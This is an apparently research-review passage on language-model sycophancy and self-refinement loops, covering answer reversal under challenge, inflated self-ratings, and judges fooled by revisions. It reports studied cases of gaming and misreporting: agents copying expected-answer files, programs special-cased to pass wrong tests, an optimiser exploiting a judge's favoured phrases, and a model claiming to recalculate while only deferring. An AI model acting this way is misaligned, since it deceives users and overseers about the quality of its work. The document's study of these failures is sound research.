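Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, investigated why models abandon correct answers. They gave nine models 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." All nine became less accurate, though the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1.6 points. When they repeated the prompt for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81% of the questions.

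When asked to reconsider, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 58.8% of its correct answers. Its accuracy was 69.6%, so if it had ignored its first answer and solved each question afresh, it would have abandoned at most about 30% of those correct answers. The model therefore had a strong tendency to switch, beyond what solving the questions again would explain.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Zhang and colleagues used a "tuned lens", a small decoder that turns the internal state at each layer into a guess at the next word. In their example, the probability of the right answer rose steadily from layer to layer when the model first answered. After "Are you sure?", the more probable answer switched back and forth between yes and no and ended on the wrong one. Across the Llama models, such internal switches occurred with an average frequency of 14.1% after the request, compared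 with 8.3% during the first answer.

They then replaced the question with the statement "You are wrong." Llama-3-8B's internal preferences were almost the same in both cases, and it abandoned 58.2% of its right answers after the question and 58.4% after the statement. The researchers conclude that a seemingly fair request can work like a denial. The evidence is consistent with this, but the comparison of internal preferences again doesn't include a neutral re-ask, and any two follow-ups might resemble each other more than either resembles a first answer. GPT-4o also responded differently to the two prompts, abandoning 11.3% of its right answers after the question and only 5.3% after the statement.

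The researchers also wanted to study closed models, so they deleted parts of the conversation and measured how each deletion changed the probability of the final answer. When a model had abandoned a right answer, the request to reconsider tended to have more influence than the original question. They call this prompt bias, and it suggested the easy remedy of repeating the question after the request. They also tried fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further. The table shows accuracy on BoolQ, with the share of right answers each model abandoned in brackets.

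| Model | First answer | "Are you sure?" | Question repeated | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 (11.3) | 83.6 (6.0) | 87.7 (0) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6 | 62.5 (34.0) | 67.4 (23.1) | 76.2 (0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 49.2 (58.8) | 52.4 (52.8) | 70.3 (0) |

Repeating the question reversed most of GPT-4o's loss but little of Llama's, and all three models' final answers were still slightly or substantially worse than their first ones.

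After fine-tuning, none of the three models abandoned any correct answers, but the accuracy figures imply that two of them also corrected far fewer wrong ones. The training used ten example conversations for each GPT model and four for Llama, all showing a model that kept a right answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had corrected 52.3% of its wrong answers before the training, and its small accuracy gain afterwards is consistent with correcting only about 6%. For Llama, the same calculation gives a fall from 67.7% to about 2%. These two models mostly learned to stick to their answers. GPT-4o still corrected roughly a quarter of its wrong answers, compared with 29% before, so it does seem to have become more selective. The effect also carried over to programming problems, where GPT-4o's introduction rate fell from 21.9% to 7.0%.

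### Doubt without an alternative

An objection such as "No, it's Sydney" expresses disagreement and supplies an answer at the same time. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then replayed the same first answers with different follow-ups:

| Follow-up | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers abandoned (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
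|---|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly" | 4 | 12 | 55.5% |
| Answer again, but change only if sure | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Empty challenge | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Wrong answer named | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Wrong answer named, with a challenge | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |
| Right answer named | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Right answer named, with a challenge | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |

After the empty challenge, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers, six times as many as after the neutral re-ask, so the expression of doubt caused most of the losses. The model corrected only 15% of its wrong answers after the same challenge. The doubt prompted it to change its answer without indicating a better one, and an open trivia question has many more wrong answers than right ones.

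Naming an answer gave the model a direction. Qwen adopted the right answer in 70% of the cases where it had been wrong, and it gave up 65% of its right answers when the user named a wrong one. Those rates are so close that the model can hardly have been checking the user's answer against what it knew. Oddly, an explicit challenge made the wrong answer less persuasive. (Most of the right answers lost in the table's last row are artefacts of the automatic scoring.)

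Other models were far better at telling good corrections from bad ones. With the challenge wording, Phi-4 accepted the right answer in 50 of about 60 cases where it had been wrong, and gave up only 8 of about 140 right answers.

Tran also examined the 81 questions that Qwen still got wrong after one re-ask. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two. Starting a fresh chat or offering the option to abstain corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. In tests with four models, a sentence retrieved from reference documents corrected 90 of 111 such errors when it contained the answer and 20 of 330 when it didn't.

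In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test, Gemma also often couldn't give the right answer even when it detected a mistake. On such questions, asking a model to reconsider without giving it new information can make it abandon right answers and is unlikely to fix many wrong ones. However, Tran's main tests used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions with short factual answers. A model that can recalculate its answer has another way to check it.

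### Challenges with an argument

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged each model's correct answers with arguments the model itself had written. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. In one session, a model wrote arguments of one to ten sentences for each wrong option. In a fresh session, it answered the question, and if it was right, the researchers showed it one of those arguments and asked again.

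When asked to reconsider, the seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. The next most stable models after Qwen were Gemma-4-26B at 23.0% and GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. All the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off. The rate also varied by subject, averaging 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes.

The study is designed to separate the effect of an argument's content from that of social pressure, so its challenges leave out phrases like "I think you're wrong". But they introduce the argument as reasoning that supports another choice "as correct", which is itself a hint. The average reversal rate was 48.4% with one-sentence arguments and 50.2% with ten-sentence ones. If detailed reasoning caused most of the reversals, ten sentences should have been much more persuasive than one. A challenge that named the other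 option without giving an argument would have shown how much the reasoning mattered.

All seven models reversed their answers more often when the researchers told them that they had written the argument in an earlier session. The reversal rate rose by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. This is a concern for self-refinement, where the criticism always comes from the model's own earlier output. It also complicates the idea that a model would check its work better if it knew less about who wrote it.

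The study covers only right answers, so it can't show whether the same models would accept a good argument when they were wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested models on both right and wrong answers. It collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and presented one model's answer to the other as a user's rebuttal. About half of the first answers were right, and whenever the first answer was wrong, the rebuttal was right.

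All eight models switched answers less often when their first answer was right. After a rebuttal with full reasoning, they switched on average in 45.2% of cases where they had been right and 66.4% where they had been wrong. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5% and 49.0%. The pattern held for every wording, but the wording had a large effect on how often the models switched. When told "The answer should be C", with no reasons, they switched in 75.7% of cases where they had been right and 92.9% where they had been wrong.

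This much selectivity raises accuracy when half of the first answers are right. But if 90% were right and users challenged every answer, then at the average rates for full rebuttals, models would correct about 7 answers in a hundred and change about 41 from right to wrong.

Kim and Khashabi also showed the models both arguments side by side and asked which was more accurate. All eight models except GPT-4o mini chose the challenger's answer less often than they had in conversation. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned 80.3% of its right answers in conversation and 43.4% when comparing the arguments side by side. The arguments were the same, so for these seven models much of the switching came from how the disagreement was presented.

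### Separating deference from updating

An objection can be a good reason to change an answer, even when the user doesn't explain it, because it can be evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. An answer that draws an objection then has only a 50% chance of being right, because right answers that draw objections (0.8 × 0.15) are as common as wrong ones that do (0.2 × 0.6). In most of these experiments, however, the user objects to every answer, so an objection provides no evidence that the answer is wrong.

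A single reversal rate can't distinguish this kind of updating from deference, or either of them from an unstable answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. In a matched control, they deleted only the pushback line, so they could subtract the changes that occurred without pressure.

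On 240 short moral dilemmas, how much a model yielded to a user's opposing opinion had almost no correlation with how much it yielded when the user only expressed doubt (rank correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points more than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opposing view, and 4.7 points more when the user expressed mild doubt about the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.9 points after the opinion and 15.2 after the doubt. A benchmark that used only the opposing opinion would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one that used only the doubt.

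Low confidence explains much, but not all, of the movement. Huang and Zhang measured confidence by sampling each model's answer 21 times before applying any pressure. The opposing opinion moved answers about 40 points more when the samples had been noticeably split than when all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten most uncertain dilemmas and 17.5 points on those where every sample had agreed. Dilemmas with unanimous samples were so common that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the models that the opinion moved most.

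When the replayed answer was one the model rarely gave in the samples, most models readily abandoned it whatever the user said. These reversals are mainly returns to the model's usual answer, but a raw reversal rate would count them as sycophancy.

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the researchers also used arithmetic problems, in which two counters change over many rounds, to test whether pressure moved a model towards the right answer and whether the model wrote out any new working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, with a gap of 65.2 points after mild doubt. Without pressure, 15% of its replies showed numerical working. Under four of the six polite challenges and opinions, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies reached the right answer. The pushback seems to have helped by prompting the model to do the calculation.

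Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly the reverse. After seeing an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and it switched in 98% of the replies that contained no visible working. In one transcript it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong value that agreed with the user. Both models would score high on a simple count of reversals, although only Haiku was clearly deferring.

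Visible working is an imperfect sign of calculation, since a model can calculate without showing the steps, and only six models took the arithmetic test. Still, the controls together are much more informative than the reversal rate alone. A neutral replay controls for ordinary instability, repeated sampling measures confidence, and testing both right and wrong answers shows whether the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

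It is hard to train or prompt a model to accept good corrections while rejecting bad ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models accept a user's wrong assertion with how often they accept useful new information. The two rates rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. The comparison includes prompts designed to reduce sycophancy, so a prompt that makes a model resist bad corrections may also make it resist good ones.

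*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports the same trade-off for several training methods and for interventions made while the model is running. Sycophancy and rational updating appear to use overlapping parts of the network, and an attempt to adjust one without the other brought modest improvements in some models. A lower reversal rate is therefore weak evidence of a better model unless researchers also measure whether it still corrects its wrong answers.

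### Where the tendency comes from

The usual explanation blames preference training. In this late stage of a model's development, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the judges like agreement, the model learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops this account, in which biased comparisons produce a biased reward and training then amplifies the bias. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.)

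In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues disputed that it is the main cause. They tested three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. One of their three benchmarks, which covers mathematics and medicine, measures how often a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one when given a series of rebuttals. The table shows that percentage after each stage. "Example training" is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies.

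| Model | Initial training on text | Example training | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training lowered the rate of abandoning correct answers in two models and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. On all three benchmarks, which also cover agreement with opinions and flattering advice, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their later scores.

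This is good evidence about these three models, but it doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy in general. Much of the example data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so the small models may have picked up its effects from that data. The researchers acknowledge this. They also found that the preferred replies in the comparison data showed more sycophancy than the rejected ones, as the usual explanation predicts.

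In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of models from five families and found two behaviours with different origins. Every model trained only on text deferred to claims in the prompt. These models mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every later version did. This seems to conflict with the high initial rates in the table, probably because rebuttals that propose an answer or cite a source also test deference to a claim.

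Yao and colleagues also report that when an objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. In Huang and Zhang's moral dilemmas, by contrast, confidence made a large difference. The two studies used different models and questions, so it remains unclear how strongly confidence protects an answer.

In 2023, Laban and colleagues had suggested a simpler explanation. Challenges may be rare in training conversations and may mostly follow real mistakes, so a model would learn to respond to a challenge by changing its answer. They tested the idea by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 10,000 artificial conversations. In half of them, a model corrected a wrong answer, and in the other half, it defended a right one. When the examples came from three tasks and were mixed with ordinary instructions, the drop in accuracy after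 a challenge shrank from 9.5 points to 3.8. When they came from only one task, the drop grew to more than 17 points.

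## Self-assigned scores that rise while quality does not

Many refinement loops have the model rate its answer as well as criticise it, and use the rating to decide whether to keep a revision. If the same model writes and judges, its mistakes in the two roles are likely to overlap. Suppose a model mistranslates a Yoruba word as "four" because it has learned the wrong meaning. It will then miss the error when it checks the translation. If it also tends to overrate formal wording, it will give a more formal version of the same sentence a higher rating. The loop will accept that version as an improvement, even though the error remains.

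### Measuring self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work. They define *self-bias* as the average difference between a model's rating of its own output and the true score, with both on the same scale:

self-bias = average of (self-rating − true score)

It follows that any rise in the self-rating has two parts:

change in self-rating = change in true score + change in self-bias

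A constant self-bias does little harm in a loop that keeps the higher-rated version. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The loop can keep a worse version when the judge overrates some versions more than others.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. They chose these languages because models already translated major languages so well that there was little room for improvement. They also tested the models on Self-Refine's 30-word task and competition mathematics problems. They used 100 examples for each language and each of the other tasks.

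For translation, the model listed the errors in its latest version and rewrote it, for up to ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

### The diabetic mice

One Yoruba sentence quotes a researcher who now has four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated it and revised it twice:

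| Version | GPT-4's translation | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes | −11 | −11 |
| Second | Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes | −10 | −12 |
| Third | Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes | 0 | −11 |

In the first version, the animals' age becomes their number, the mice become rats, and the animals develop diabetes instead of recovering from it. Neither revision fixes any of these errors. Most of the changes replace words with synonyms, such as "he added", which becomes "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". GPT-4 rated the third version error-free.

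The same thing happened on average. A graduate student rated 50 of each model's Yoruba translations before the first revision and after the tenth:

| Model | Self-rating | Human rating | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.1 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 8.4 → 17.6 |

GPT-4's self-rating rose by 6.4 points while the human rating fell by 0.1, so the growth in self-bias accounts for the whole rise. GPT-3.5's self-bias grew the least, but only because it had little room to grow. GPT-3.5 gave its first translations nearly perfect ratings, and the human rater put them near the bottom of the scale. (The last column is the difference between the two ratings. For Gemini's first translations, the paper itself gives 9.6.)

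One rater and 50 sentences are a small basis for a general claim. For the other translation results, the true score came from BLEURT, a program trained to predict human ratings by comparing a translation with a reference. By that measure, self-bias grew in all six models. The Yoruba translations did not measurably improve on either BLEURT's scores or the human rater's.

### How selection inflates a rating

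The rule for accepting revisions could produce much of this rise by itself. The loop discards any version with a lower self-rating, so the surviving version's rating cannot fall. Suppose a first translation and its ten revisions are equally good, and the model's ratings miss the true score by random amounts with a standard deviation of 4 points, a figure chosen only for illustration. The highest of the eleven ratings will then be about 6.3 points too high on average, which is close to GPT-4's rise.

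Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation, because choosing the highest of many unreliable ratings was enough to inflate the score. Three open models each wrote several independent Yoruba translations, and the researchers kept the one that the model itself rated highest, with no critique or revision. Llama-2 7B's self-bias rose from 8.75 with a single translation to 20.9 with the highest-rated of 32. Mixtral's rose from 12.4 to 18.5 and DeepSeekMoE's from 14.8 to 18.5.

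### Words and mathematics

In the 30-word task, the true score was 1 if the text contained every required word and 0 otherwise. GPT-3.5 included every word in about 2% of its initial texts and about 20% by the fifth round, after which progress levelled off. Its own estimate of its coverage rose much faster. GPT-4 started at about 40% and overrated itself more in the early rounds. Xu and colleagues suggest that a few missing words are harder for a model to notice than many.

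Self-bias also grew on the mathematics problems, where the answer key supplied the true score. It still grew when the researchers replaced the model's self-rating with a vote. The model generated ten more solutions, and the most common answer replaced the current one if the two differed. Later votes then tend to agree with the current answer whether it is right or wrong, so agreement becomes weaker evidence of correctness.

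### What the revisions improved

Xu and colleagues scored the Yoruba translations with UniEval, a program that rates several qualities of a text separately, to find out what the revisions were improving. Fluency and understandability scores rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, even though the translations were no more accurate. People checked the accuracy result but not these scores.

Another experiment tested whether models favour text written in their own style. A separate translation system produced 100 translations, and each of the three models paraphrased them without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini rated the original translations more harshly than BLEURT did. The paraphrases received lower BLEURT scores than the originals, but the models treated them as improvements. This suggests that models prefer wording like their own, although they may also have failed to notice that the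 paraphrases lost some of the meaning.

Larger models and accurate feedback both reduced self-bias. Among Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, self-bias levelled off only in the largest, after about five rounds. This comparison covers one model family and one language, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size in general.

The feedback came from InstructScore, a program that compared each translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but did not supply corrections. Over five rounds, all three models' translations improved according to BLEURT. With this feedback, GPT-4 corrected the animals, their age and their recovery in two revisions of the mouse sentence, and the human rating rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 could therefore translate the sentence but had not noticed the errors in its first attempt. This result shows what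 accurate feedback could achieve, but it does not show what a user can expect, because the feedback relied on a reference translation.

### Essays with human graders

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* has stronger human evidence. The experiment started with 23 human-written college application essays. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. This cycle ran five times, and each new version replaced the last regardless of its score.

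The researchers hired 23 annotators who had studied or taught humanities subjects. Three annotators graded each version, using the same rubric as the models. No annotator saw two versions from the same series of edits, so none could reward an essay just for having changed.

GPT-3.5 and the human annotators gave the original essays similar overall scores. As the edits continued, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell after the last edit. This divergence is an example of in-context reward hacking. GPT-4 also overrated its edited essays, but the effect was weaker, and the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

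The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the conversation that produced it. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 could judge the essays fairly well, and something about judging them within the loop inflated its scores. In the translation experiments, by contrast, the judge's scores became more inflated even though it saw no earlier versions. There, the loop kept the highest-rated version, which it never did with the essays.

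The judge may have given higher marks partly because it saw that the author had followed its earlier advice, but this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers showed the author and the judge either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant, even though a judge that saw three rounds still had plenty of its own advice in view.

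The researchers propose that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. This fits the pattern but is still a hypothesis. Each setting had only 23 starting essays, so a real gap may not have reached statistical significance.

GPT-3.5's scores and the human scores both kept rising on only one part of the rubric, conventions. For depth, details and style, the human scores levelled off after one edit or eventually fell. Grammar has relatively settled rules, which probably makes it easier to correct and to judge. The loop improved the essays in this respect, even as its overall scores became misleading.

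### Restyling that readers like

A model's self-rating can rise more than the true score because the revisions change only the text's style, because the model misjudges the text's quality, or because the revisions exploit a flaw in the scoring. Each explanation requires different evidence to support it, and none requires the model to intend anything.

Restyling is harmless if it leaves the meaning intact, so showing it requires separate ratings for meaning and style. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, collected such ratings on a large scale. Models translated literary texts in seven language pairs and revised their translations. Professional translators then assessed the work of four models, more than a million translated words in total. The table shows how the ratings changed when the prompt simply asked for a better translation:

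| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |

The translators preferred the revised versions overall, so these loops improved the translations. But accuracy rose only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose first translations were by far the least accurate. The other three models gained most in style and terminology. Tan and colleagues emphasize fluency more, which dominated their automatic ratings, but the human fluency scores of these three models were already around 90 out of 100.

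Translators also compared passages from DeepSeek-V3's first and final versions side by side. They judged the final version more fluent in 76.5% of cases and less fluent in 2%. For accuracy, they preferred the final version in 50% of cases and the first in 15.7%, and called the rest ties. Almost all of the accuracy advantage came from Spanish, where they preferred the final version in 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties. In German they preferred it in 14 of 27, about what chance would give.

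Further tests suggest that the models were rewriting broadly rather than looking for errors. DeepSeek-V3 changed about 21% of the words, but it was no more likely to change words it had been unsure of when translating than other words. Low confidence is only a rough sign of error, especially in literature, where many wordings can be right. DeepSeek-V3 assigned the revised text a higher probability than its first translation as a piece of writing, but a lower probability as a translation of the source.

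When DeepSeek-V3 revised its translation with the source visible, a model judge's fluency score rose by 2.6 points and its accuracy score fell by 0.2. When the source was hidden, fluency still rose by 2.0 points, but accuracy fell by 3.8. Most of the fluency gain therefore didn't depend on being able to check the meaning. Asking the model to focus on accuracy raised its accuracy score by 1.0 point, so the wording of the request can partly counter *stylistic drift*, the tendency of revisions to move a text towards the model's own style.

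This drift may be welcome in a novel, but a small loss of accuracy matters more in a medical leaflet. The loops in this study kept every revision without rating it, so the drift doesn't depend on a flawed score. But if a loop uses a score that rewards fluency, restyling alone can raise the score.

### Sincere misjudgment

A model makes an honest mistake when it misjudges its own work because it is a weak judge in general. To show that this is the cause, researchers need to test the model on work that nobody has revised to get a higher rating from it. If it makes the same mistakes there, the revision loop didn't create them.

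*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026), by Wahi, describes such mistakes in self-improving systems used commercially to review contracts, check legal compliance and assess code. In each system, a model rewrites the instructions given to another model, and the system keeps the instructions that score best. Because the system reuses these instructions, a bad revision can affect many later answers.

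One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The program repeatedly reserved memory without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge also praised another program as defensive for silently discarding its errors. It had identified the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully might not have helped.

Four attempts at rewriting the code judge's instructions brought no lasting gain in its agreement with reference scores. When Wahi then made the judge write its reasons before its score, exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, which Wahi considers the only reliable gain. But that is a rise from 23 matches to 28 among 54 code directories, and the original instructions had produced 25. Human experts had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated against the experts had scored the rest. The evidence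 is suggestive and comes from a single run.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a much larger effect from a related change in a training experiment. The judge's false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before seeing another model's.

A judge can also correctly apply a criterion that is too narrow. In *ASTRA* (2026), a model judge checked whether reports on technical support tickets covered all the expected topics, and sent them back for up to five rounds of revision. Average completeness rose slightly over 987 tickets, but accuracy improved in 16.2% of the reports and worsened in 24.8%. The judge was checking coverage, so its approval was not good evidence that a diagnosis was right. Once the system had used the available evidence, further rounds could only rephrase or expand the report.

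### Exploiting a flawed score

Exploitation is harder to establish. Researchers need to identify a feature that the judge overrates, then show that revisions add more of it and that adding it raises the judge's score without raising the true score. Ideally, they would also run the same loop with a different judge and find that the feature doesn't become more common.

Most of this evidence comes from Wahi's compliance system. One judge, which checked whether an agent's reasons for flagging a contract clause matched a human reviewer's, gave too much weight to certain standard phrases. The optimising model rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a preamble full of those phrases. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. No control used a different judge, but given the gap between the two measures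 and the content of the rewritten prompt, the most likely explanation is that the new instructions exploited the judge's bias.

The optimiser doesn't need to understand the flaw to produce such a result, as Wahi notes in the more theoretical paper. A loop that keeps higher-scoring versions will collect edits that raise the judge's scores without improving quality, even if those edits first appear by accident. In one early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Human scores tended to be near the middle of the scale, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt as the best one.

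Other cases look more deliberate. Some agents in early tests found files containing the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test, while the same system passed 68.1% without access to the files. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the exact expected text. That note helps explain what happened, but the difference between the two runs is enough to show that the score was inflated.

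One of the 47 cases was also impossible to pass honestly, because its answer key wrongly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The system also applies fixed checks that a model judge cannot overrule. These checks blocked or reversed 13 changes in roughly 50 rounds. A model reviewer had approved six of the 13, but those six lowered the pass rate in testing, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

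These observations come from one company's systems and a single model family, and most of the tests had fewer than 20 cases. They show that the failures can occur in practice, but not how common they are.

Researchers have more control when they plant a flaw, because they know in advance what exploiting it would look like. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flaws planted in written instructions for creative writing and coding tasks in 50–70% of cases. Having the models revise the instructions themselves typically reduced the flaw by more than 90%, so the models could often recognise a bad criterion that they would otherwise have followed.

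### Wrong tests in programming

Programming allows a similar experiment in which a computer can check the true score. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 184 competition problems and, for each, swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, making both tests wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed and could revise the program. A separate set of hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

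All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed fewer hidden tests after revising. Claude had kept improving over successive rounds on the original problems, so the wrong tests probably caused its decline. These scores came from outside the model, so a loop can go wrong in this way without any self-bias.

The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the harmful changes into types, after checking its labels against their own on 50 examples. For most models, the most common type, making up 40–70% of harmful changes, was a program that solved a different problem from the one stated. The models seem to have treated the failed test as a sign that they had misread the problem, which is a reasonable mistake when tests are usually right.

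Some programs instead had a special case that returned the expected output for one particular input. This is much clearer evidence of exploitation, because the special case can pass the visible test without helping to solve the problem. Most models rarely added such special cases, but they made up about half of the harmful changes by one small Qwen model that had been further trained on programming tasks.

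GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a wrong test and changed it back when a correct test failed. Its 879 harmful changes came from only 30 problems, while Claude's 698 came from 57. Claude's errors tended to accumulate. Counting only harmful changes would make GPT-5 look worse, even though it solved more of the problems.

### Where self-bias is small or negative

Models don't always favour their own work. *RefusalBench* (2025) compared how often models approved their own outputs with how often other models approved them. On one data set, GPT-4o approved 100% of its own outputs, while other models approved 91.9% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 88.0% of its own outputs, while other models approved 96.7% of them. On a second data set, the differences grew to 20 points in GPT-4o's favour and 26 points against Claude. Approval by other models isn't a true measure of quality, but the contrast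 suggests that the size and direction of the bias depend on the model and the task.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist good corrections to their own drafts, using simple instructions such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. A program confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model that had written the draft rejected 15.3% of these edits, while a different model that saw the draft afresh rejected 20.4%. With 85 drafts, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that models were defending their own work.

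The comparison is imperfect because the other models differed widely in strictness. It also covers only four mid-range models and rules that are easy to check.

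## Whether revisions follow the feedback and the stated objective

A model can improve its answer without following its own criticism. The improvement may come from having a second try, or from changes the model would have made whatever the criticism was. But when Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion's written advice to a gradient, they implied that the feedback determines the direction of the revision, so different feedback would have led to a different revision.

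### What a gradient does

Suppose a program has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and its error is a² + 3b². The gradient is the list of rates at which the error grows as each number grows, here 2a and 6b. Gradient descent moves each number a little way against its rate:

new value = old value − step size × gradient

At a = 2 and b = 1, the error is 7 and the gradient is (4, 6). With a step size of 0.1, a becomes 1.6, b becomes 0.4, and the error falls to 3.04. If the gradient's signs are reversed, the same step size raises the error to 13.44. As long as the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against the gradient reduces the error.

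Most of the evidence on whether text can work like a gradient comes from prompt optimisation, in which a system repeatedly rewrites the standing instructions it gives to a model. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, describe the analogy as three requests. The system asks a model how its answer should change to score better, then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and finally to rewrite the prompt accordingly. The second request stands in for the chain rule, which multiplies the effect of the answer on the error by the effect of the prompt on the answer. The analogy has no equivalent of the step size, and a small edit isn't guaranteed to have a small effect.

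Models can follow feedback that indicates how to change an answer. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, distinguish "this coffee is too hot", which indicates which way to change the temperature, from "the temperature isn't right", which doesn't. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find the lowest point of four mathematical functions without seeing the formulas. When the models received the true derivatives, their final guesses after ten steps were about as good as those of ordinary gradient descent. The models did worse when they received only a history of guesses and scores.

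However, the feedback in that experiment was a gradient, so the result shows that models can use a gradient but doesn't show that written criticism resembles one. The researchers also had a model revise prompts for writing poems with a fixed number of syllables per line. The results improved steadily, but the system kept a new prompt only if it scored at least as well as the old one, which would produce steady improvement even from random edits.

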